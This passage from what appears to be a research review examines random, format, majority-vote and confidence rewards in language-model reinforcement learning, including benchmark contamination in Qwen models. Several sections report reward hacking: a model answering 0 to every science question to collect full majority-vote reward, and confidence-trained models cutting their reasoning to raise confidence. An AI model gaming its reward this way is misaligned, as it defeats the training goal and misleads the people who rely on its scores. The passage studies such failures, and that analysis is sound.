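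Without any training, the placeholder text produced the highest score, 68.8% on MATH-500, which is 19.4 points above the official prompt's score. The last column below is the score divided by the share of readable responses.

| Prompt | Score | Readable | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Qwen prompt | 49.4 | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1% | 77% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4% | 74% |
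| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1% | 66% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% | 82% |

With Hochlehnert's prompt, the model scored 61.6% in Shao's own test, so the prompt alone accounts for about 12 points of the 15-point gap between the two groups' starting scores. Most of this improvement comes from a larger share of readable answers.

The placeholder text worked differently, mostly by improving the answers. It raised the score by 19 points, whereas a change in the share of readable answers alone would have raised it by about three. The reason the answers improved is unclear. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's sensitivity to its prompt, but this describes the effect more than it explains it. They add that other randomly chosen text doesn't always help. The placeholder's score of 68.8% is a poor baseline because they singled out that prompt for its high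 score on the test itself.

Still, the result raises doubt about how much the random reward helped. After 300 steps of training with random rewards, the same model scored 70.8% under the official prompt, only two percentage points more than the untrained model scored with the placeholder text.

Shao and colleagues then trained the model with each prompt. Runs with the official, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar final scores, although their starting scores were up to 14 points apart. The measured gain could therefore differ by about 14 points because of the prompt used. Shao and colleagues suggest that training easily brings out most of the habits that a prompt can bring out.

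In the follow-up post, the team acknowledge that papers report different baselines because they use different prompts, which makes their absolute scores harder to compare. They maintain that the main results hold across prompts. The abstract of Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision still reports gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correctness rewards, both from a baseline of 49.4%.

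### Which results hold up

Correctness rewards improve Qwen base models. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, models trained this way beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, and one beat the 1.5B version by 22. These gains are roughly half as large as many papers reported, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions scored higher still. Among the models they tested that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR was clearly better than its starting point across the tests.

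Comparisons between trained models are the safest because the starting score cancels out. In Shao's experiment, training with the correctness reward led to a final score 15 points higher than training with the format reward, whatever the model's true starting score was. The majority-vote reward led to a final score only two points below that of the correctness reward, so it remains a close substitute on MATH-500 after correcting the starting score.

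The finding that substitute rewards often fail on Llama and OLMo models also holds, because a low starting score would exaggerate the gains from these rewards rather than hide them.

Some other results do not depend on understated starting scores. Zhu and colleagues, who found that penalties alone achieve 95% of GRPO's gain, measured a starting score of 63.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full MATH test. RENT still outperforms the format reward on MATH-500 for the three models whose starting scores Hochlehnert's tests confirm.

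The claim that random rewards nearly match correctness rewards is poorly supported. The recalculated gain from random rewards is 6.5 points, which is less than half the gain from correctness rewards, and changing the prompt can produce a gain just as large. The 92% ratio for stock phrases is no better supported.

A standardised test can still understate a model's starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B at 3.3% on MATH-500, about the same as the 3.0% in Shao's study. Yet Zhao and colleagues raised the same model to 53.0% with a single pass of self-certainty training. The model could almost certainly do much of that mathematics beforehand, so the standardised score is probably far too low. Gain ratios for this model won't mean much until someone finds a prompt that works for it before training.

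## Memorised test problems and tests on new ones

If a new prompt can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score about as much as a random reward can, both probably draw on something the model had before training. Shao and colleagues think this was a way of reasoning, while *Reasoning or Memorization?*, by a team mostly from Fudan University, argues that it was memorised answers. The MATH problems and their solutions have been public since 2021, and a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text could easily have seen them. If it did, a substitute reward might raise the score just by making the model more likely to recall solutions, and the gain would disappear on new problems.

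### Completing unfinished questions

The team tested for memorized problems by cutting off each test question partway through and having models continue it. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only that opening, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question and answered that one.

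The table shows the results of giving the models the first 60% of each problem. "Completed" means the model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. The last two columns show how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered the original problem correctly.

| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama3.1-8B | Qwen right, from 60% | Qwen right, from whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
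| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, but Llama completed only 3.8%, so guessing probably explains few of Qwen's completions. Qwen also completed none of the problems from 2025, which are newer than the model. Other Qwen models have the same weakness. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems, and the base versions of Qwen3 completed 21.8% (4B), 32.0% (8B) and 43.6% (14B).

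A model could memorize a question without its answer, then reconstruct the question and solve it. The AMC results suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized some answers too. Given the first 40% of each problem, it reproduced only 30 of the 83 questions exactly but answered 36 correctly, compared with 44 when given the whole problem. This is a strong hint but not proof, because some of its reconstructions may have differed from the original only in wording, and it could have solved those without having memorized the answers.

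The chat template suppressed much of this recall. When the team wrapped the MATH-500 problems in Qwen's official template, the share of right answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2% on truncated problems and from 72.2% to 50.6% on whole ones. The team concludes that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model adapting to the template and returning to the score it could already get without one.

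The 72.2% is higher than any of the untrained model's scores in the previous section, and higher than the 70.8% it reached after Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards. Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training many times and found that successful runs levelled off at around 70%. Random rewards may therefore have only restored accuracy that the template had lowered. But Shao's correctness-rewarded model scored just six points above 72.2%, so even the correctness reward added little beyond that level on this test.

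### Arithmetic that no model has seen

Qwen has memorized test problems, but that doesn't show that substitute rewards work by helping it recall them. Qwen is also good at mathematics, and a strong model might benefit from almost any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that if Qwen's mathematical ability were the explanation, the same rewards should still help on problems it can't have memorized.

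The team wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate such problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then builds longer expressions by joining two shorter ones with a randomly chosen operation. One five-step problem is:

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. The program produced 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 steps.

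The team trained on the five-step and ten-step sets separately, using 700 problems from each and keeping 300 for testing. A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so the score measures how close its answer is to the correct one. To estimate what the untrained model could already do, the team took the best of its 16 attempts at each problem.

With the correctness reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed that best-of-16 level. With random rewards, or with the model's most common wrong answer as the label, training was unstable and brought little or no gain. With the inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer, performance collapsed quickly. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved reliably only with the correctness reward, though it didn't pass its own best-of-16 level. The other rewards pushed it below its starting score.

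The team says that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation, but the new problems also differed in kind from the old ones. MATH-500 problems require a method, while RandomCalculation mostly requires accurate long arithmetic, at which Qwen is not especially strong. The training problems also changed, from competition mathematics to arithmetic. A closer test would keep Shao's training and change only the test problems. The team also left out the format reward, whose benefits are the most likely to carry over to new problems.

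Random rewards can improve performance on new problems, where memorized answers can't explain the gain. Performance improved in some of the runs by Mao and colleagues on newly generated arithmetic, and on the logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?*, which used the same Llama model that failed on RandomCalculation.

The Fudan team also compared responses before and after random-reward training. On MATH-500, the wording and token probabilities changed less than on RandomCalculation, and the numbers in the model's answers had high probabilities both before and after. The team interprets this as a sign of memorisation, but a model that simply found MATH-500 easier would probably show the same pattern.

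### Looking for recall inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on incorrect labels, with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B as controls. They classed a test problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text. During training, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In the control models, it rose on both. After training, Qwen was also better at completing truncated versions of the MATH-500 problems it had newly learned to answer, which links the gain to recall more directly than the Fudan team's test does.

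To locate the change among the network's 28 layers, Yan and colleagues ran the untrained model, replaced its internal activity at one layer with the trained model's, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Replacing the output of the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, recovered more of that accuracy than replacing the output of the attention blocks. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it.

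Recovery is high in so many layers that it doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, so changing the trained model gives more useful evidence. Yan and colleagues restored the original feed-forward weights in a few layers at a time and tested the model on problems they had classed as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
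| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. These layers contribute to the gain but can't produce it alone. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on the Minerva problems, below the untrained model.

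It is less clear that the layers retrieve memorized answers. The untrained model scores 78% on MATH-500 problems it supposedly failed, so it could probably have solved many of them under slightly different conditions. A model that learned to finish its solutions would also turn wrong answers into right ones, and Yan and colleagues would count those problems as leaked. They also treat Minerva Math as contaminated, although Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the Fudan test. If the same layers matter on a test with so little sign of memorized text, they may do something more general than retrieve memorized answers.

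The control models have a similar weakness. Llama and OLMo showed none of Qwen's patterns, but they also improved very little with incorrect labels. The patterns could be missing because the models had not memorised the answers, or because there was little improvement to trace. A better control would be a model that improves with incorrect labels but has not seen the test.

Qwen3-8B complicates the account further. It completed truncated questions, and its scores rose substantially when it was trained with incorrect labels, much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's did. But its ability to complete questions changed less with training, and replacing its internal activity produced a pattern like that of the control models. Some other measurements resembled those from Qwen2.5-Math, with the main change at layer 33. Yan and colleagues attribute the mixed result to weaker recall, but if so, recall probably doesn't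 explain most of this model's gain.

Their final experiment gives a rough estimate of how many problems depend on the mechanism. When a detector at layer 19 flagged a prompt as similar to leaked ones, the program halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to solve, and the model now failed 19 of the 128, or 15%. The true share could be higher, since the intervention was mild and might have left much of the recall intact.

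Scores barely changed on four newer or less familiar tests, but the detector flagged only three of their 330 problems, so the program hardly ever intervened. The stable scores therefore aren't evidence that the intervention spares real reasoning. The small gain on LiveMathBench seems to have little to do with memory. Answers to the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and existing ability.

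### Gains outside the Qwen family

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the main explanation for gains from random rewards, because these rewards also help models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, which is suspected of contamination. They used random rewards to train a Llama 8B model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the test problems, gained much less, though Shao and colleagues did eventually get gains from it.

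They also argue that their training data was clean. It came from DeepScaleR, whose sources include AMC and AIME problems, and none of those sources is named in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But the list does include NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 competition problems and solutions that also contains AMC and AIME problems. The Fudan results for AMC and AIME 2024 suggest that Qwen's training data included many such problems.

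The contamination claim is about the test problems, so clean training data wouldn't settle it. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes worked even without real questions, so training on entirely new problems could still make a model better at recalling the answers to old ones. To settle the claim, researchers need to check whether the gain appears on new test problems, but Chen and colleagues tested mainly on MATH-500.

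Their Llama result has the same limitation. They say in one place that both the base Llama model and the model that taught it show contamination on MATH-500, but elsewhere they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated. If the first statement is right, the gain on MATH-500 could come from recall. The result does show that random rewards can work outside Qwen, which the simplest version of the contamination argument seemed to rule out.

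Their own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random marks. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are correct. Under a correctness reward, the correct responses' total reward above the group mean is:

c × (G − c) / G

A coin flip makes that total zero on average, so the formula also gives the expected loss, which they call damage. With 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 when eight are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The variance of the loss is a quarter of its expected value, so training should be smoother for a model that is usually right. This fits their experiments, in which models that started near 70% had steadier curves than those that started near 50%.

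The formula doesn't explain why accuracy should rise, though. The expected loss always equals the whole signal a correctness reward would have supplied, so a stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with four correct responses out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 12. Chen and colleagues add that when most responses are correct, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers and less from rewarding wrong ones. This makes harm less likely but still doesn't push the model towards right answers.

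Model strength helps explain the RandomCalculation result. If random rewards help only where a model is already accurate, they should fail on ten-step arithmetic whether or not Qwen has memorized MATH-500. The model-strength and memorization explanations predict different results on new problems that the model finds easy, but neither the Fudan team nor Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of such problems.

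### Right answers among the wrong labels

Shao's incorrect-label experiment has a different kind of contamination, because some of its "incorrect" labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these labels by hand and found that eight were right. Some had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers and the reference listed only one, and others because the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form.

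They then checked the full set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, a program compared the labels with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that didn't match. They removed the labels found to be right, which were 16.4% of the total (the figure Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey), leaving 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes in GPT-5's judgements. However, the first sample had eight right labels out of 20, which would happen only about 1% of the time if 16.4% were right overall. Either that sample was unlucky or some right labels remain.

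Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels and compared it with a model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model trained with a format reward, and on some tests scored up to 5.6 points lower. It still beat the untrained model on single attempts, but scored up to 6.1 points lower than that model with several attempts per problem. The model trained on correct labels solved more problems than the untrained one at every number of attempts.

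Wrong labels can therefore still raise a single-attempt score, as Shao and colleagues reported, but apparently no more than rewarding the format does. The model could easily match the wrong labels because they were its own earlier answers. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its responses to AIME problems were about 30% shorter.

The right labels probably don't explain the whole difference from Shao's result, where the incorrect-label run finished only 5 points behind the correctness run on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times as high and trained for about 600 steps instead of 300, which would give wrong labels more opportunity to do harm. Their experiment with rising shares of wrong labels, described earlier, also suggests that the right labels explain only part of the difference. If the loss grew evenly with the share of wrong labels, mixing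 16% right labels back in would recover only about a point and a half.

They also replaced each label with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model then scored 7 to 28 points lower than before training. Unlike Shao's coin flip, this method rewards a response only if it gives one arbitrary number, so the model learns to produce numbers unrelated to the problem.

Ordinary human errors in training data also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original.

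### How much contamination explains

Memorization probably explains a substantial part of the Qwen2.5-Math models' gains on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. The closest comparison with new problems is between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In Shao's experiment, three substitute rewards raised scores by about 10 points on the 2024 problems, but none raised them by more than 4.5 on the 2025 ones. If the two years were equally hard, familiarity with the problems would explain more than half of the 2024 gain. The 2025 problems may be harder for Qwen, in which case familiarity would explain less.

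There is no reliable way to divide the MATH-500 gain among recalled answers, better formatting and code reasoning. They can also overlap in one response, since Qwen sometimes completed a truncated question and then answered it with Python code. The 15% from the neuron experiment is the most direct estimate of recall, but is probably too low.

Contamination explains much less of the improvement on other tests. The format reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues tried roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on Minerva Math, a test on which even the larger 7B model shows almost no sign of memorization. The gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic and logic puzzles can't come from memorized answers.

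In these studies, only the correctness reward reliably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems. Old tests hide this difference between rewards. When a model can recall the answers, training it merely to respond in the usual way may raise its score nearly as much as teaching it to solve the problems.

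## Other models, other tasks and larger scale

Most of the runs described so far trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems for a few hundred steps or less. Shao and colleagues found early on that substitute rewards often fail on other model families. Later studies have also varied the subject matter, the model's earlier training and the length of the run, which gives a better idea of where these rewards stop working.

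### Science questions and graph puzzles

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, science questions (physics, chemistry and biology) and computer-generated graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, some science, and very few puzzles of this kind. For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved on at least one but not all of 16 attempts.

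They then compared the correctness reward with self-certainty and majority voting, using 1,024 training problems. Training with self-certainty collapsed for every model and subject. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics under both rewards, although the rewards kept rising.

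Qwen2.5-3B improved on science when trained with majority voting, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question. In one response, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose had to be dissolved in 100 grams of water, then put 0 in the box. All its responses agreed, so it earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues' model similarly came to answer 1 to every question, but its text was incoherent by then. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning was still sound, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that majority voting mainly damages the tokens of the final answer.

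Wilson and colleagues found that majority voting pushes two Llama models in the same direction as the correctness reward, but they measured this only at the start of training. Their finding does not necessarily contradict the Llama result, because a reward can push a model in the right direction at first and still ruin it over several hundred steps.

Training on only half of the correctness reward worked better on science than either substitute. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues reinforced only correct responses in one run and penalized only incorrect ones in another. Both methods did about as well as ordinary GRPO on single attempts, whether trained on eight problems or 1,024. The researchers used each batch of responses for only one update, so these runs come close to the ideal case in which both halves push the model in the same direction.

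### How soon the reward stops rising

Rahman and colleagues think that a model can learn from a poor reward if its training reward rises slowly when it is trained with a good one. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. To compare models, they trained each one with the correctness reward on eight problems, with 64 attempts at each problem in every step. A model could earn a high reward by memorizing the eight answers.

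| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | +25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | +32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | +7.3 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | +21.0 |
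| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | +9.1 |

The Llama models reached saturation much sooner than the Qwen models and gained less. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing the answers while Qwen was learning methods that carry over to other problems. The pattern is less clear within the Qwen family, where Qwen2.5-1.5B reached saturation sooner than the math version but gained more on MATH-500.

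The gains on MATH-500 may also reflect models learning to finish their solutions and box the answers, which is simpler than learning new methods. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.0 points, though the puzzles can't have taught it much algebra. Shao and colleagues got almost exactly the same gain from that model with random rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained as much from eight science questions as from eight mathematics problems. (An appendix lists its gain from mathematics as 42.6 points instead of 32.1, but even then science produced three quarters as much.) The prompts for all three subjects include an instruction to box the answer, so training on any of them teaches a model to do this. A run with a format reward would have shown how much of the gain came from it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, so it probably had less to gain in this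 way.

Rahman and colleagues examined reasoning faithfulness to explain why some models reach saturation sooner. A response is faithful if its reasoning supports its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Another language model judged each response as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. Different judge models agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for one pair and 0.65 for another (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

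Many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics didn't follow from its reasoning. But in science nearly all the models' correct answers did, and on the graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. Faithfulness alone therefore separates the models on only one of the three subjects. Rahman and colleagues get a consistent ranking by measuring how varied the faithful responses are, but with so few combinations of model and subject, it isn't hard to find a measure that ranks them correctly.

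### Preparing Llama for majority voting

The better test was to change the model before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and pretrained a second version further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They then fine-tuned each version on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either long worked reasoning or only the final solutions. This gave them four models, which they trained with majority voting, with eight correctly labelled problems, and with wrong labels on 70% of the problems.

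With majority voting, only the two models that had learned from worked reasoning improved substantially. The one without extra pretraining made more modest gains. The one with both kinds of preparation did best on every test in the main comparison, gave more faithful responses than the other three models and took longer to saturate. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens was not enough on its own, and the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

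So majority voting doesn't always fail on Llama models. But Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to prepare the model, keeping only worked solutions that reached the right answer, so correctness had already shaped it before majority-vote training began. This filtering may have been unnecessary, because Gandhi and colleagues found that examples with wrong answers prepared Llama just as well for a number game. Nobody seems to have tried wrong worked solutions before majority-vote training. Rahman and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show whether the same preparation would let a model learn from self-certainty, which had failed even on Qwen2.5-Math.

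Wu and colleagues had already argued that results like these depend on the match between a model and a task, which they judge partly by how many problems the model can solve in several attempts. This fits the results better than a division into Qwen and Llama. The Llama model did not benefit from most substitute rewards on mathematics, but it improved with random rewards on their logic puzzles, where it was already strong. Conversely, wrong labels harmed Qwen more on the graph puzzles than on mathematics.

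### Confidence rewards for programming

Programs are harder to check than mathematical answers because they need good tests and a safe place to run the code, so a reward that needs neither would be useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO using a test-based correctness reward with four rewards for confidence, on 6,753 competition programming problems. The four are self-certainty, low token entropy, the log probability of the chosen tokens, and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. Each is an average over the tokens in the response.

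They left out majority voting because two programs can do the same job with different text, which makes votes hard to count. Comparing the programs' outputs would avoid this problem, but that again requires running them.

The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With the test-based reward, it reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench at step 100. The token-entropy run peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. The self-certainty run fell to 9.3% by step 200.

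By step 100, the average response in the confidence runs had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, compared with about 5,300 under the test-based reward. Considering alternatives and checking work produces many uncertain tokens, so a model can raise its average confidence by skipping these steps. Words associated with such reasoning became less than half as common. Some runs later failed in the opposite way, producing responses that nearly filled the 8,192-token limit.

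Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. After self-certainty training, the model was more confident in both its right and wrong programs, and the confidence scores of the two groups overlapped more than after training with tests.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the small model with a longer response limit and on two larger models. The table gives single-attempt scores on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

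| Model | Test-based reward | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 (probability disparity) | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 (probability disparity) | 15.5 |

On the 1.5B model, no confidence reward beat random rewards, so by that stage confidence gave no useful information about which programs worked. On the 7B model, the best confidence reward beat random rewards by less than two points, and Jin and colleagues consider the two kinds of reward comparable.

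Qwen3-4B is the exception. Self-certainty beat the test-based reward by 6.9 points, and the lead lasted to the end of the run. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to benefit, but size alone can't explain the result, because the larger 7B model did not benefit. Qwen3-4B was by far the most accurate of the three, so its confidence may have been a better guide to correctness. Self-certainty's lead vanished on problems from February to May 2025, where it scored 26.3% and the test-based reward scored 26.5%. Qwen3-4B is also the only model without a random-reward run, which would have helped explain its gain.

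Training first with a confidence reward might still reduce the number of tests needed later. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with the test-based reward brought the 1.5B model to 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the start. After 80 or 105 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with tests brought it to only 12.5% or 12.0%, because the collapsed model gave very similar responses each time, which left GRPO with little to compare. The early switch saves tests only if 40 steps of test-based training from scratch would have given a score below 15.1%.

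Jin and colleagues recommend a moderate number of responses per problem and a high sampling temperature, but this advice is less well supported. With self-certainty, 8 or 12 responses appeared safer than 16, although those runs stopped at step 70 or 80 while the run with 16 continued to step 200. A higher temperature gave a slightly higher peak and a lower final score, so it helps only if training stops before the score falls. Their other recommendation, to put the effort into obtaining real tests where possible, follows more directly from the results.

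### What the learner brings

Two studies of OLMo models show how much depends on the model's state when training begins. In one, the experiment by Mao and colleagues described earlier, two copies of OLMo2-7B were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards but improved by different amounts, so the difference must have come from the models themselves.

A test score doesn't predict this difference. Mao and colleagues found two other copies that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. With the same correctness reward, the best run reached 8.5% from one copy and 55% from the other.

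OLMo2 began to respond to the correctness reward during its original training, and only later to random rewards. The correctness reward added an average of 0.4 points to a checkpoint from early in pretraining and 79.5 points to one from the end. The effect of random rewards was much less stable. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

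The timing also depends on the task. Partway through pretraining, OLMo2 trained with the correctness reward already reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. On Python programming, gains from correctness and random rewards first appeared at the same stage of pretraining.

Random rewards can also seriously damage a strong model. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' view that accurate models are relatively safe under random rewards. But they also say that a model's strength depends on the problems, and OLMo 3 may have been much less accurate on the 100 training problems than on GSM8K.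 Clay and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning of language models doesn't meet the conditions under which random rewards help.

### Larger models, longer runs and agents

Nearly all controlled comparisons of rewards use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model tested with a format reward and, separately, a correctness reward seems to be the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, which Xin and colleagues trained. The format reward's gain ratio was only slightly lower for this model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but both belong to the model family most responsive to substitute rewards.

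Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries included much larger models, up to 685 billion parameters, and correcting human errors in the labels helped every model. This is good evidence that accurate rewards still matter in very large models, but it doesn't show how much of the gain a format or majority-vote reward would have achieved.

The leading laboratories have published little that bears directly on the question. The closest result is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduces a method for fine-tuning a model on its own labels, chosen to be coherent with one another. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and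 coding, where answers are easiest to check.

The comparison was with human labels, and both assistants learned from a reward model, so this was not a control for the correctness reward. It does show that self-generated labels can be useful in a model of that size. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the method also matched training on reference labels. Wilson and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning with self-generated labels will do badly on this kind of problem, where a model repeatedly makes similar mistakes, but the TruthfulQA result comes from fine-tuning.

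Training on self-generated rewards has mostly worked poorly in long runs, and larger models have not been reliably less prone to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed when majority voting supplied the reward. In two model families, the larger model collapsed sooner, as measured by the Model Collapse Step of He and colleagues. But these runs lasted at most about a thousand steps and used fairly small sets of problems, so they don't show what would happen with much more varied data or with the safeguards a large laboratory might add.

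There is even less evidence on agents. Jin and colleagues tested only self-contained programming problems, and they say it is an open question whether their findings apply to work across a whole code repository. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and its result may be a set of changed files, with no short answer to use in a majority vote. A format reward for valid tool calls would be easy to build, but there appears to be no published comparison of it with a correctness reward on long agent tasks.

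It would therefore be a mistake to apply a ratio from a 7B model on MATH-500 to the training of current frontier models. One reason to expect a lower ratio is that laboratories usually start from a model that already finishes and formats its answers, so a format reward has little left to fix. Another is that a stronger model may be better at exploiting a faulty reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model can't exploit a flaw if it never produces the kind of response that triggers it, and they cite a Llama model that resisted such exploitation when Qwen models of similar size did not.

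However, a stronger model's majority answer is right more often on problems of a given difficulty, so majority voting matches the correctness reward more closely. Laboratories can also choose problems on which the model's majority answer is reliable.

Frontier training may also use more informative rewards than the right-or-wrong mark in these experiments. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem that it solved on about 4% of attempts. A reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10%, while a reward that also gave partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They built the partial-credit reward from the problem's known solution, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training. But it shows that a correctness reward can have a small effect in an experiment because the reward contains little information, rather than because of a limit on what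 reinforcement learning can teach.
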